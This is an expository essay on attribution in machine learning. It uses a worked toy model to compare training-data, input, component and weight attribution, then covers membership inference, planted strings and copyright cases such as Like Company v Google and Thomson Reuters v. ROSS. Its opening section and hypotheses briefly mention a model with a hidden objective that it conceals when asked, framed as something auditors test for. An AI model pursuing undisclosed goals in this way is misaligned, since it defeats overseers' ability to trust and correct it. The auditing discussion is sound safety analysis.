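# Which Kind of Attribution Copyright, Accountability and AI Safety Claims Require

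## What kinds of attribution are there, and what does each measure?

In machine learning, attribution means tracing something a model does back to whatever produced it. Researchers use the word for several kinds of measurement. Some estimate which training examples shaped a model, some score the parts of an input by their effect on an answer, and others look inside the model for the units or numerical weights responsible. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) notes that critics have called the term overloaded even within research on language models. The paper's working definition treats attribution more broadly still, as acknowledgement that a model in some way used a certain work to produce an output.

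The ambiguity matters because people now bring claims about AI systems to courts, regulators and auditors, and these claims depend on different facts. A novelist may allege that a company copied her books. A loan applicant may want to know why software turned him down, and an auditor may suspect that a model has a hidden objective, a goal it pursues but does not disclose when asked. All three can ask for "attribution", but they would need different experiments, and some may not need an attribution experiment.

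### A model small enough to work by hand

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. The input is whatever the user supplies. For a language model, this is text, which software splits into fragments and converts into numbers. The output may be a score, a category, or a probability for each possible next word. To get from the input to the output, the model computes intermediate values called activations, which change with every input while the weights stay fixed. During training, which happens earlier, software adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples, the training data. An output therefore depends directly on the input and the weights, and on the training data only through the weights.

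Take a model with two input features, x1 and x2, and three internal units. Units h1 and h2 both copy x1, and h3 copies x2. Training does not touch the copying. The output is

f = w1·max(h1, h2) + w2·h3

where max picks the larger of two numbers. Training sets w1 and w2 by least squares: the software chooses the weights with the smallest total squared error on the examples and, if several choices fit equally well, takes the smallest weights (the minimum-norm rule). There are three training examples. A and B are identical, with x = (1,0) and a target of 4. C has x = (0,1) and a target of 1. The weights w1 = 4 and w2 = 1 fit all three exactly.

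Given the input (1,1), which is not in the training set, the model outputs 5. The rest of this section is about what accounts for that 5. The setup deliberately includes two identical training examples and two identical units, because the methods' results differ when there are duplicates.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare training-data, input and component attribution and argue that they share most of their techniques: perturbing something and observing the output, taking a derivative, or fitting a simple linear approximation. The three kinds differ in what they assign scores to. Attribution to weights is a fourth kind, with its own literature.

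### Different training data

Training-data attribution estimates how a model or an output would differ if particular training examples had been absent or had carried a different weight. In Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, the definition has three parts that an investigator must fill in: the behaviour to explain, the training entity to credit (a word, a document, a whole dataset) and the measure of influence. The plainest measure is the leave-one-out effect. For an example z in a training set D,

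LOO(z) = f(D) − f(D without z)

where f(D) is the output, on one fixed input, after training on D.

If we remove A and retrain, B still fixes w1 at 4, so the output stays at 5 and A's leave-one-out effect is zero. B's effect is zero for the same reason. If we remove only C, no example constrains w2, so the minimum-norm rule sets it to zero and the output falls to 4, giving C an effect of 1. Removing A and B together lowers the output by 4, to 1.

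So A and B together account for most of the output, even though removing either one alone has no effect. Many practical methods assume this doesn't happen. *Bergson* (2026), which describes an open-source library for data attribution, explicitly assumes that the effect of removing a set of examples roughly equals the sum of their leave-one-out effects. For A and B that sum is 0, but the actual effect of removing both is 4. When forty websites republish a news story, each copy is in much the same position as A, because if it is deleted, the other thirty-nine still have the same effect.

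The score of 1 for C is also somewhat suspect because it depends on the minimum-norm rule. If training had started w2 at a random value, a model trained without C would have kept that value, and the effect of C could have been almost anything. A leave-one-out effect therefore depends on both the dataset and the training procedure. Measuring it also takes a lot of computation, because every removal requires a new training run. For large models, researchers mostly use influence functions, which are formulas that approximate the effect of reweighting an example without retraining.

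### A different input

Input attribution, also called feature attribution or saliency, holds the weights fixed and varies the input. It scores the parts of one input by their effect on one output. A common formula is gradient times input,

R(i) = x(i) · ∂f/∂x(i)

in which the derivative is the rate at which the output rises as feature i rises. For the input (1,1) this gives x1 a score of 1 × 4 = 4 and x2 a score of 1 × 1 = 1. Occlusion, the other basic method, sets one feature to zero and records the drop in output. Without x1 the output is 1, a drop of 4; without x2 it is 4, a drop of 1. The two methods agree here because the model, seen from outside, is just 4·x1 + x2.

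Multiplying the gradient by the input can reverse the ranking of features. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use a model that predicts future capital from two investments as 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment ranks far higher. If someone put 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, gradient times input gives 1,050 and 100, so the first ranks higher. Both results are correct, but the derivative measures what an extra unit would add, while the product measures what the existing units added. Ancona and colleagues call the derivative "local" and the product "global". *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) reverses these terms, so anyone comparing two expert reports should check which convention each follows.

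Gradients and occlusion can give different scores in more complex models. Suppose the toy model capped its output at 3. At (1,1), a small change in either feature would then make no difference, so gradient times input would score both at zero. Occluding x1 would still lower the output from 3 to 1.

All of this concerns only the function from input to output, not how the model computes it or where it came from. Some methods are designed to have this property. Integrated Gradients, which averages the derivative along a path from a baseline input to the real one, gives identical scores to any two networks that compute the same function, as Zhang and colleagues explain. The toy model would get the same 4 and 1 if it had one copying unit instead of two, or if it had been trained only on A and C.

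Many chatbots use retrieval, which means they fetch documents when a user asks a question and place them in the model's input. Wührl and colleagues distinguish the influence data has as context in this way from the influence it has through training. If x2 stood for a retrieved article, input attribution would measure its influence, and an investigator could do this by deleting the article and running the model again. The same article might also be in the training set, and its effect through training would be a separate quantity.

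### Altered internals

Component attribution keeps the input fixed and changes what happens inside the model. A component may be a neuron, a layer, an attention head (a unit that moves information between words in a language model) or a feature extracted from the activations. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, define the task as estimating how the output on one example would change if a given set of components were ablated. Ablating a component means switching it off, usually by overwriting it with zeros. The investigator chooses how finely to divide the model. Shah and colleagues divided one image classifier into 2,306 components and another into 82,944.

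Ablating h1 in the toy model leaves the output at 5, because max(0, 1) is still 1. Ablating h2 alone also has no effect. Ablating both lowers the output by 4, while ablating h3 lowers it by 1. An auditor who ablated one unit at a time would therefore conclude that h1 and h2 don't matter, even though together they produce most of the output.

One remedy is to ablate many components at once. COAR, a method from Shah and colleagues, switches off random subsets of components tens of thousands of times and fits a score to each component, so that the scores add up to a prediction for any subset. Fitting scores this way to all eight on-off settings of the toy model gives h1 and h2 two points each. This is an improvement because it finds both components, but it also predicts a drop of 2 when only h1 is removed, and the real drop is zero. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that additive scores misdescribe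 a model whose parts interact, but report that the scores still accurately predict the effects of new ablations in large vision and language models.

They also warn that, in all such work, ablating a component does not remove it. The rest of the model still receives a zero, which may never occur in ordinary use, and part of the measured effect may be a response to that value. Activation patching partly avoids this problem by using values from a real run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the method with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The investigator first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. Both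 sentences are in English and concern a location, so the test does not pick out the parts of the model that handle those shared features.

Patching has two directions. Noising copies an activation from a corrupted run into a clean one and shows whether the original activation was necessary for the behaviour. Denoising copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one and shows whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. For the toy model, let the clean input be (1,1), with output 5, and the corrupted input (0,1), with output 1. Noising h1 leaves the output at 5, since h2 is still 1. Denoising h1 restores the corrupted run's output to 5. Unit h1 is therefore sufficient for the behaviour but not necessary. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, explains this combination by redundancy. If the model used the smaller of h1 and h2 instead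 of the larger, noising h1 would break the behaviour and denoising h1 alone would restore none of it.

The choice of direction can therefore decide what an audit reports. *reward-lens* (2026), which documents a toolkit for examining models that score answers, makes noising the default. An auditor who kept this default and patched one unit at a time would list h1 and h2 as irrelevant. The choice of corrupted input matters as much, because patching detects only what differs between the two inputs. Unit h3 has the value 1 in both runs above, so patching it changes nothing in either direction, although ablation measured its contribution as 1.

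Real models are seldom as redundant as this one. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup heads", attention heads that take over a job when researchers disable the head that normally does it. In one measurement they cite, the backups compensated for about 70 per cent of the loss. Disabling the head still had a measurable effect, but it showed less than a third of the head's true importance.

### Altered weights

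Parameter attribution identifies which weights a behaviour or stored item depends on. Its counterfactual keeps the input the same and changes some of the model's weights. In the toy model, setting only w1 to zero lowers the output from 5 to 1, and setting only w2 to zero lowers it from 5 to 4.

Weight attribution overlaps with component attribution. Shah and colleagues, for example, ablate an image filter by zeroing its weights, then attribute the effect to the filter. Patching an activation affects only one run, whereas zeroing w1 changes every answer in which x1 plays a part. Anyone who wants to delete something from a model, or correct it permanently, therefore needs to know about its weights.

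Single weights in a large network rarely do anything recognisable alone, so recent methods first break the weights into pieces that may. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) treats a piece as causally important on a given input to the extent that it cannot be ablated without changing the output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter test. Its method searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal changes the output most, and accepts a decomposition only to the extent that the output stays the same under that removal.

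In the toy model, zeroing either of the weights that copy x1 into h1 and h2 leaves the output unchanged, so a test of one weight at a time would dismiss both. Zeroing both lowers the output by 4, an effect that an adversarial search over combinations would find. Bushnaq and colleagues applied their method to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights, tiny by current standards, and used their findings to rewrite by hand the part of the model that predicts emotions.

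Training on A alone or B alone would also have given w1 = 4, so inspecting w1 cannot show which training data produced it.

### Dividing the credit

One-at-a-time removal assigns 1 of the 5 points to C and leaves the other 4 without an owner. The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation, deals with this by letting the contributors join in sequence. It records what each one adds on arrival and averages over every possible order:

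φ(i) = (1/n!) · Σ [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ]

Here n is the number of contributors, the sum runs over all n! orders, P is the set of contributors who arrived before i, and v(S) is the output when only the members of S are present. If the contributors are training examples A, B and C, whichever of A and B arrives first adds 4 and the other adds nothing. Each arrives before the other in half the orders, so each gets 2. C always adds 1, so the three shares sum to 5.

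Shapley's rule applies equally to examples, components and input features. For the output of 5, with zero as the value of anything absent, the results are these:

| Contributor | Drop when removed alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Training example A | 0 | 2 |
| Training example B | 0 | 2 |
| Training example C | 1 | 1 |
| Unit h1 | 0 | 2 |
| Unit h2 | 0 | 2 |
| Unit h3 | 1 | 1 |
| Input feature x1 | 4 | 4 |
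| Input feature x2 | 1 | 1 |

The rows for examples and the rows for units match exactly. Zhang and colleagues are right that the techniques carry over from one kind of attribution to another, so a score is uninformative unless readers know what was removed and from what.

The Shapley value is appealing partly because it is the only rule that meets all four conditions listed by Deng and colleagues. A contributor that never changes anything gets zero, and interchangeable contributors get equal amounts. The amounts add up to the whole. If the quantity to be divided is a sum of two quantities, each contributor's value is the sum of its values for the two. Meeting these conditions does not settle whether the division is a fair basis for payment. Calculating the Shapley value exactly for training data also takes a lot of computation, because it needs a model for every subset of the examples. That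 means eight models for the toy model and about 10^30 for a set of one hundred examples.

Attribution to input features takes less computation, but "absent" is hard to define because a model of this kind has to receive some number for x1. *Feature Attribution*, a set of Harvard lecture notes (Acharya and de Raaij, 2026), describes three ways to replace an absent feature, and they give different answers on the toy model. Using zero gives an attribution of 4 to x1 and 1 to x2. Using values from randomly chosen training examples gives four-thirds to x1 and two-thirds to x2, because the comparison is now with the model's average output of 3. Using values only from training examples that match the features still present gives 2.5 to x1 and −0.5 to x2. The attribution to x2 is negative, even though raising x2 always raises the output, because in the training data a 1 for x2 goes with a 0 for x1,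 and so with a low output. The mathematics does not determine which of these is the true attribution.

### Records and resemblance

Two other kinds of evidence are often called attribution, though neither measures an effect. Provenance evidence consists of records or tests showing that somebody obtained, held or used a work, such as a download log, a list of training files, or a statistical test of whether a text was in the training set. A log that lists A proves that the developer trained the toy model on A, even though the leave-one-out effect of A is zero. These findings don't conflict, so an expert would be wrong to offer the second as a rebuttal of the first.

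Similarity compares an output with a work. Suppose someone had published an example D with x = (1,1) and y = 5, which the developer never had. D would match the model's output exactly, while C, which does contribute to the output, looks nothing like it. Wührl and colleagues list text-similarity functions, influence functions and Shapley values among the existing techniques for linking an output to training data. They note that string matching may work for some facts but not for an author's style. A close match is a good reason to look for a copy or a causal link, but it doesn't establish either by itself.

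Records also differ from the other methods in timing. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), a survey of ways to trace what language models produce, distinguishes techniques that build traceability into a system in advance from techniques that infer origins afterwards. A log cannot be created retroactively, and if the developer did not keep one, or will not disclose it, inference may be an outsider's only option.

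### Three pairings to test

Writing on attribution tends to match each kind of claim with one kind of method. Zhang and colleagues nearly do this in a passage on regulation. For a model with biased behaviour, they suggest using input attribution to find discriminatory patterns in how it treats inputs, training-data attribution to trace problematic samples or copyright infringements, and component attribution to locate the parts that need adjusting. These matches are plausible, but at this point they are hypotheses.

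Whether a copyright claim needs training-data attribution depends on the legal question. A rights holder who wants a share of revenue may have to show influence, and Ma (2025), in *Data Attribution*, names copyright compensation as an application of the technique. If the question is whether the developer made a copy, a measured effect of zero doesn't rule that out, since the developer certainly used example A and its measured effect is zero.

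A right to an explanation of an automated decision would call for input attribution, as people often assume, if a list of scores told the person what they are entitled to know. The scores would also have to not depend too heavily on choices such as the value that replaces an absent feature. Zhang and colleagues raise the possibility that input attribution shows no reliance on a sensitive feature while component attribution finds neurons that encode a biased pattern.

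The remaining hypothesis is that exposing a hidden objective requires component attribution, because the model's own account of its goals is in doubt. The hypothesis would fail if the model's behaviour or training data alone could reveal the objective. It would also fail if tests on components regularly missed the relevant ones, as one-at-a-time ablation misses h1 and h2.

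## How can someone show that a work was used?

A developer either trained a model on a text or did not. How much the text changed the model is a separate question, as example A in the toy model showed. Someone who only has to prove use can therefore look for evidence that would be different if the developer had not trained on the text, without measuring the text's influence.

The evidence that a work was used is, roughly from strongest to weakest: admissions and documents from litigation, dataset records, unique strings that the owner planted before publication, statistical tests of the model, and resemblance between the model's outputs and the work. The order isn't strict, because a long verbatim passage is a form of resemblance but usually proves more than a statistical test.

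### Admissions and records

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US suit by book authors, the 2025 ruling on training relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions, with no technical analysis of the model, according to *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026). The settlement that followed also used a list of downloaded books. Suno, a music generator, likewise admitted use when the German collecting society GEMA sued it. If a company admits using a work, the claimant doesn't need to test the model to prove use. Without an admission, a claimant in the United States can turn to discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's documents.

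Dataset records are the next kind of evidence, and they differ in what they prove. A download log proves that the company obtained a book, but the company may have filtered the book out before training. A list of the files that went into the training run shows whether the book was included.

A few developers publish their training data. The Allen Institute for AI does so for its OLMo language models, and its tool OLMoTrace finds long stretches of a model's answer that occur word for word in that data and displays the documents that contain them. If one of those documents is the claimant's article, and not just a review that quotes it, the claimant has proved use. The match doesn't prove that the article produced the answer, since the model may have learned the phrase from another document or assembled it from common words. If OLMoTrace finds no match, the article may still be in the data,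 because the tool searches only for the words of that one answer.

### Membership inference, step by step

Most developers publish no such data, so an outsider may have only the model to examine. Membership inference is a statistical test of whether an example was in a model's training set. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) presented an early version as an attack on privacy. One of the paper's datasets held hospital discharge records, where membership alone reveals that someone was a patient.

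For a language model, the tester starts by measuring how well the model predicts the text. The usual measure is the loss:

loss(x) = −(1/L) · Σ log p(t(i) | earlier tokens)

Here L is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the text x, and p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. If a text had two tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the loss would be (0.69 + 1.39)/2, or about 1.04. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so a low loss is some evidence that a text was one of them.

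A model's low loss on a text is weak evidence that it trained on that text, because almost any model has a low loss on, for example, a boilerplate legal clause. Better tests therefore subtract a reference model's loss on the same text. If the reference model never trained on the text but otherwise resembles the suspect model, the subtraction removes most of the effect of the text's inherent difficulty.

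The tester then sets a threshold using a comparison set of texts that the developer cannot have used. If 1 in 100 of these texts passes the threshold, the test has an estimated false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The tester then scores the disputed text and declares it a member of the training data if it passes.

### Why the comparison set matters

The false-positive rate is the number a court would want, since it is the chance of accusing a developer who did nothing. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that nobody can establish it this way for a large commercial model. They define the rate for one fixed text x:

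FPR = Pr[ T(f, x) ∈ S ], where f is trained on D without x

T is the test score and S is the range of scores that count as membership. The probability is over training runs. To estimate it directly, someone would have to train the model repeatedly on the same data without the disputed text. An outsider doesn't know the data, and the retraining would be too expensive even for the developer. Testers instead keep the existing model and vary the text, which gives a different probability.

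Zhang, Das and colleagues illustrate the difference with an extreme case. Suppose that luck in training gives half of the models trained without x a loss of 0 on x, and the other half a loss of 1. On every other unseen text, all of these models have a loss of 1. A tester who takes any loss below 0.5 to mean that a text was in the training data will find no false positives in the comparison set and report a false positive rate of zero, although the true rate for x is 50 per cent.

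Real comparison sets fail when they differ from the disputed works in ways unrelated to training. A newspaper might compare its old articles with those it published after the model's training cutoff. The new articles mention new events and people, so the model may predict them less accurately even if it was trained on none of the old ones. On several published benchmarks built this way, simple classifiers that didn't use the model at all were better than membership tests at separating texts labeled as training data from the rest.

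Comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff reduces that problem but limits the test to texts from that narrow window. The test may also have little statistical power, because a developer with a cutoff of February 2023 could have collected its scientific papers a year earlier, and then none of the suspect papers from January 2023 would be in the training data.

An author could also use unpublished drafts as the comparison set. Zhang, Das and colleagues object that publishing a work changes what the rest of the internet says. Even if J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could as easily have called him Leo Osborne, a model trained on Wikipedia, reviews and fan pages, but on none of the novels, would still predict the "Harry Potter" text better than the same text with "Leo Osborne" in it. The test would wrongly indicate that the developer had used the novels.

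*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes creating the comparison set by having a neutral party generate new text in the author's style. The paper makes a good case for trying this, since even randomly withheld posts by a single blogger differed measurably from the posts used in training. But synthetic text can differ from the original too, so the method must also correct for differences between human and machine writing. It doesn't restore the Harry Potter comparison either, since the web would still contain pages about the real book and none about the synthetic one.

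### What happens with a nearly perfect comparison

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, compared the same model trained with and without the disputed texts, which an outsider normally can't do. They used OLMo 2 1B, a small model for which the Allen Institute for AI had released the training data and its exact order. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair to insert. They then repeated a late stage of training covering 50 billion tokens and compared the result with the institute's own run, which was identical except at the inserted places.

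Training on a document once left a measurable trace in the model's likelihoods. In each of 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, one document was inserted once into the training data, and it gained more in likelihood than its partner in 85.4 per cent of cases. But with the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of absent documents, the test identified only 3.8 per cent of the inserted ones, or 8.8 per cent with a refined score. Tests with no reference model did little better than chance.

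When few of the candidates are members, such a low detection rate can mean that most accusations are false. Suppose a tester screens 100,000 documents, of which the developer used 200, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The test flags about 8 of the 200 and about 1,000 of the other 99,800, so more than 99 in 100 accusations are false. A court would be making a serious mistake if it read "1 per cent" as the chance that the developer was innocent.

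Use is much easier to show for a collection than for a single work. With thirteen matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80 per cent chance of detecting use at the conventional 5 per cent significance level, because small shifts that prove nothing individually add up. A newspaper with an archive is therefore far better placed to show use than a poet with one poem. Use is also easier to detect when the model has seen a work repeatedly. The test detected 79 per cent of scientific papers that the model had seen eight times, although that figure rests on only about 100 pairs.

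The test depends on comparing closely matched texts. When the researchers compared 13 scientific papers that they had never inserted with posts from a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9 per cent of trials. The model had been trained on other scientific papers, which made these more predictable. Adding more papers would not have helped, because they would all have shifted the result in the same direction. The quality of the reference model also matters. The test needed 13 pairs with the near-identical run, but 87 with an earlier public version of the model.

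The number 13 comes from one small model and one stage of its training, so it is not a general rule for audits.

Even with the comparison that Zhang, Das and colleagues call for, a single text seen once in training usually leaves too little trace in the model to show that it was used. A collection can leave enough, but the claimant needs similar texts that the model was not trained on and a closely matched reference model. Someone suing over a closed model seldom has either.

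### Copies and paraphrases

News agencies sell the same story to many outlets, and this creates a problem that retraining doesn't solve. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, took 200 groups of near-identical news stories and fine-tuned 128 copies of an open language model on varying selections of them. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. They set the membership test's threshold for a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. When an article was absent from the fine-tuning data but a near-copy was present, the test wrongly reported that the article was there 99.7 per cent of the time. Articles with no near-copies triggered few false alarms.

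Removing duplicates before training didn't fix this. After the researchers deleted stories above a similarity cutoff and retrained the model, the less similar copies that remained still produced false-positive rates of 92 to 99 per cent, against a nominal rate of 5 per cent. The test did reliably detect that the model had seen some version of the story. That may be enough for a news agency that owns the text in every version, but not for a website that alleges copying from its own pages, since the developer may have licensed the story from another outlet.

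Paraphrasing a work before training can hide its use from membership tests. Ertan and colleagues consider a developer who expects a lawsuit and rewrites the texts before training. They fine-tuned models on machine-made paraphrases that kept the meaning, then ran nine membership tests using the original texts. The tests performed much worse, though some signal remained in certain set-ups. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found that the false-positive rate dropped to 10 per cent when the related texts were paraphrases with different wording. Because these tests mostly respond to wording, they can flag a developer who never used the disputed copy and miss one who trained on a rewritten version.

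### Planting a string in advance

An owner can avoid the problem of the comparison set by acting before publication. Suppose a newspaper generates 1,000 random strings of characters, picks one at random, hides it in the code of its web pages and keeps the other 999 private. After a developer releases a model, the newspaper ranks all 1,000 strings by the model's loss on each.

If the model never saw the planted string, the lottery had no connection with the model. The planted string is then equally likely to occupy any place in the ranking, so the probability that it comes first is 1/1,000. More generally, if the newspaper counts any of the top k places among N candidates as a detection, then

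FPR ≤ k/N

and accepting the top ten places would give 10/1,000, or 1 per cent. Zhang, Das and colleagues prove this bound. It requires no retraining, because the randomness comes from the owner's draw. The model may well have an odd preference for one of the strings, but the newspaper had only one chance in a thousand of drawing that one.

If the newspaper tests 50 independently trained models that never saw the string, the chance that at least one ranks it first rises to 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5 per cent. The chance that two independently drawn strings both rank first in the same model is one in a million if the model saw neither. A court would also want proof, perhaps from a notary, that the draw preceded publication, since an owner could otherwise look at the ranking and then claim to have drawn the top string.

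The string must be meaningless, because if it named an invented town, other writers might mention the town and the model could learn the name from them. Random characters in a page's code avoid this problem, though anyone who mirrors the whole page will copy them too. Detecting the string therefore shows that the developer trained on the page or a copy of it, but not where the developer got it.

A model may not remember the string. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, tested BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, on hashes (long computer-generated codes) that already appeared in posts on a programming site. They could reliably detect hashes that occurred at least 90 times in the training data. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, found detection harder in a model with 1.3 billion weights.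 They could not detect short and medium-length strings repeated 100 times within a book. When they repeated strings of 100 tokens 1,000 times, they could pick out the planted string from a pair of planted and unplanted strings about 75 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

A newspaper can easily spread a thousand copies of a planted string across its archive, but a novelist would struggle to hide that many in one book. Developers can also easily remove them with software that deletes exact repeats, so *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) tries planting slightly different versions of each string. Other methods hide the signal in the text itself. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) uses invisible marks and ranks the planted one against unused ones. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) describes rewriting a dataset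 with a statistical bias towards certain words. The owner can later look for that bias in a model's ordinary answers, even if the company doesn't reveal the probabilities behind its outputs. Both methods address fine-tuning, where a dataset makes up a much larger share of the training data than it would in initial training.

Planted strings don't help with books that developers collected before anyone thought of planting them. Failing to detect a string is also weak evidence that the page wasn't used, because the model may have been trained on the page but not retained it.

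### When resemblance is enough

Authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books. A model trained only on reviews and Wikipedia could do the same, so a good summary is poor evidence that the developer used the book.

Long verbatim passages are different because a model is very unlikely to reproduce one by accident. Zhang, Das and colleagues treat extraction, or obtaining memorised material by prompting, as another ranking test. If a tester tries P prompts and each has U plausible continuations, all about equally likely, the chance of hitting the disputed passage by accident is at most about P/U. If a passage has 50 tokens and, very conservatively, only two continuations are plausible at each token, there are 2^50 possible passages, or about 10^15. Even after a million prompts, the chance of an accidental match would be around one in a billion.

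Real continuations are not equally likely, so the figure is only a guide. If the prompt is "1 2 3 4", the output "5 6 7 8" doesn't show that the sequence was in the training data, because it is easy to predict. The tester also has to check that the prompt didn't contain the passage and that the chatbot didn't look it up. With those precautions, extraction is strong evidence that the passage was in the training data, though again possibly in someone else's copy. Most works are never extracted this way, so a failed extraction doesn't show that the developer left the work out.

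### Training or retrieval?

A chatbot can also use an article it was never trained on, by retrieving it when somebody asks a question. *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25), the first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union, shows how easily a dispute can confuse training with retrieval.

Like Company runs Hungarian news sites. In July 2023 one of them reported that the singer Kozsó still hoped to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. A user named the website and asked Google's chatbot, then called Bard and now Gemini, to summarise the article. It did, and Like Company sued. The Hungarian court referred four questions to the EU's Court of Justice, two of them about whether training a model on press articles is lawful. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* explains why the facts didn't fit the questions about training. The article came out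 during the period of the alleged infringement, and developers usually stop collecting training data well before they release a model. Google also told the court that the chatbot drew on its search database. The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, called the reference "factually murky".

In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, considered the training questions hypothetical because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. According to Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026), his second reason was that training isn't an "online use" of press publications, which is what the publishers' right covers. He still took the view that EU law generally permits training on protected works under its text and data mining exception, if the developer has lawful access and the owner hasn't opted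 out.

He then turned to the retrieved articles. In his view, a chatbot's answer may infringe if it recognisably reuses so much of an article's expression that the user no longer needs the original, or if the chatbot bypassed a paywall to get the article. Neither condition appeared to be met on the facts before him, but he left that for the Hungarian court to decide. The opinion doesn't bind the Court of Justice, which had not yet ruled. In late November, Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, still listed the case as under deliberation.

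Retrieval is much easier to prove than training. The provider can log each page it fetches, and a publisher can test for retrieval by adding a distinctive sentence to a live article and asking the chatbot about it the same day. If the sentence turns up in the answer, the chatbot can't have learned it in earlier training.

ContextCite, an input attribution tool that MIT researchers introduced in 2024, estimates which retrieved passages an answer depended on. It removes random selections of sentences from the material given to the model and measures how probable the original answer remains. It then fits a score to each sentence, much as COAR does for components. Whoever runs it must already know what the chatbot retrieved, so it can't reveal a hidden retrieval. An article can also score zero even though the system copied it. If two retrieved articles report the same facts, the system has copied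 both, but the model may need only one of them.

### What developers must disclose

In the European Publishers Council's *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism's Expense* (2026), its director, Angela Mills Wade, responded to the Advocate General's point about missing evidence. She said that rights holders lack the information to establish "whether and how their journalism has been used", and that an absence of evidence doesn't necessarily mean an absence of use. She is right, and the weakness of membership tests on single articles supports her. But this doesn't prove that a work was used, so the practical question is what the law requires developers to disclose.

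The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The official template asks for the main datasets and, for material scraped from the web, a list of the most heavily used domains. A large publisher may learn from this that a developer scraped its site, but not which articles the developer kept. A small site may not appear on the list.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the datasets' sources or owners and whether they contain copyrighted material. A developer can fully answer that last item with "yes", without identifying any particular work. Japan's 2026 code takes a softer form, in which companies are expected to follow its principles or explain why they do not.

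The proposed US TRAIN Act comes closest to what a claimant needs. A copyright owner who believed in good faith that a developer had used a work could obtain a subpoena for records identifying it, without first suing. If the developer did not comply, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless the developer proved otherwise. An author with one book and no string planted in it could then get evidence that no test of the model currently provides.

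## What must be shown to prove that a model copied a work?

A claim that a model copied a work can mean three different things: the developer copied the work to train on it, the trained weights contain enough of the work to count as a copy, or the model reproduces the work when prompted. One can be true without the others. A developer who trains on a novel has copied it even if the weights retain nothing recognisable, and the weights can contain a song that no user ever prompts the model to reproduce.

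Copying for training involves files, so records and admissions can establish it. To show that an output reproduces a work, a claimant compares the two, and a court decides whether they are similar enough. It is harder to prove that a model's weights store a work, because nobody can inspect the weights and find a song there. Courts in Munich and London have reached different findings about such storage.

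### Copies that users never see

*Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, which the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit decided on 29 September 2026, concerned only copying for training. ROSS built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from judicial opinions. To train it, ROSS hired a contractor to prepare roughly 25,000 memoranda. Each paired a legal question with passages from opinions, labelled by how well they answered it. The contractor framed the questions using headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. Headnotes are editors' short summaries of the points of law in a case. ROSS never showed the headnotes to its users, according to National Law Review.

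The court still rejected ROSS's defence of fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. Thomson Reuters had to show that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS had copied them, but not that a headnote appeared in the search results or in the model. ROSS argued that it had copied only as an intermediate step. The judges answered that ROSS could have worked from the court opinions themselves, which are free, and had chosen the headnotes because that was easier: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." They also found harm to Westlaw's existing business and to a developing market in licences for training data.

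The ruling means that copies made for training can infringe even if users never see them, but not that they always do. ROSS's product competed directly with Westlaw and could only return existing text. According to Mondaq, the court distinguished it from systems that generate new expression and left open whether training those systems is fair use. The remaining issues and damages go to trial.

Evidence about a generative model's outputs can also affect a claim about its training, because it bears on the defence. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a US suit by book authors, even prompts designed to expose training data drew no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs did not need long matching outputs to prove that Meta had copied their books, but the lack of such outputs helped Meta establish that the copying was fair use and therefore lawful.

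### Three acts in one case

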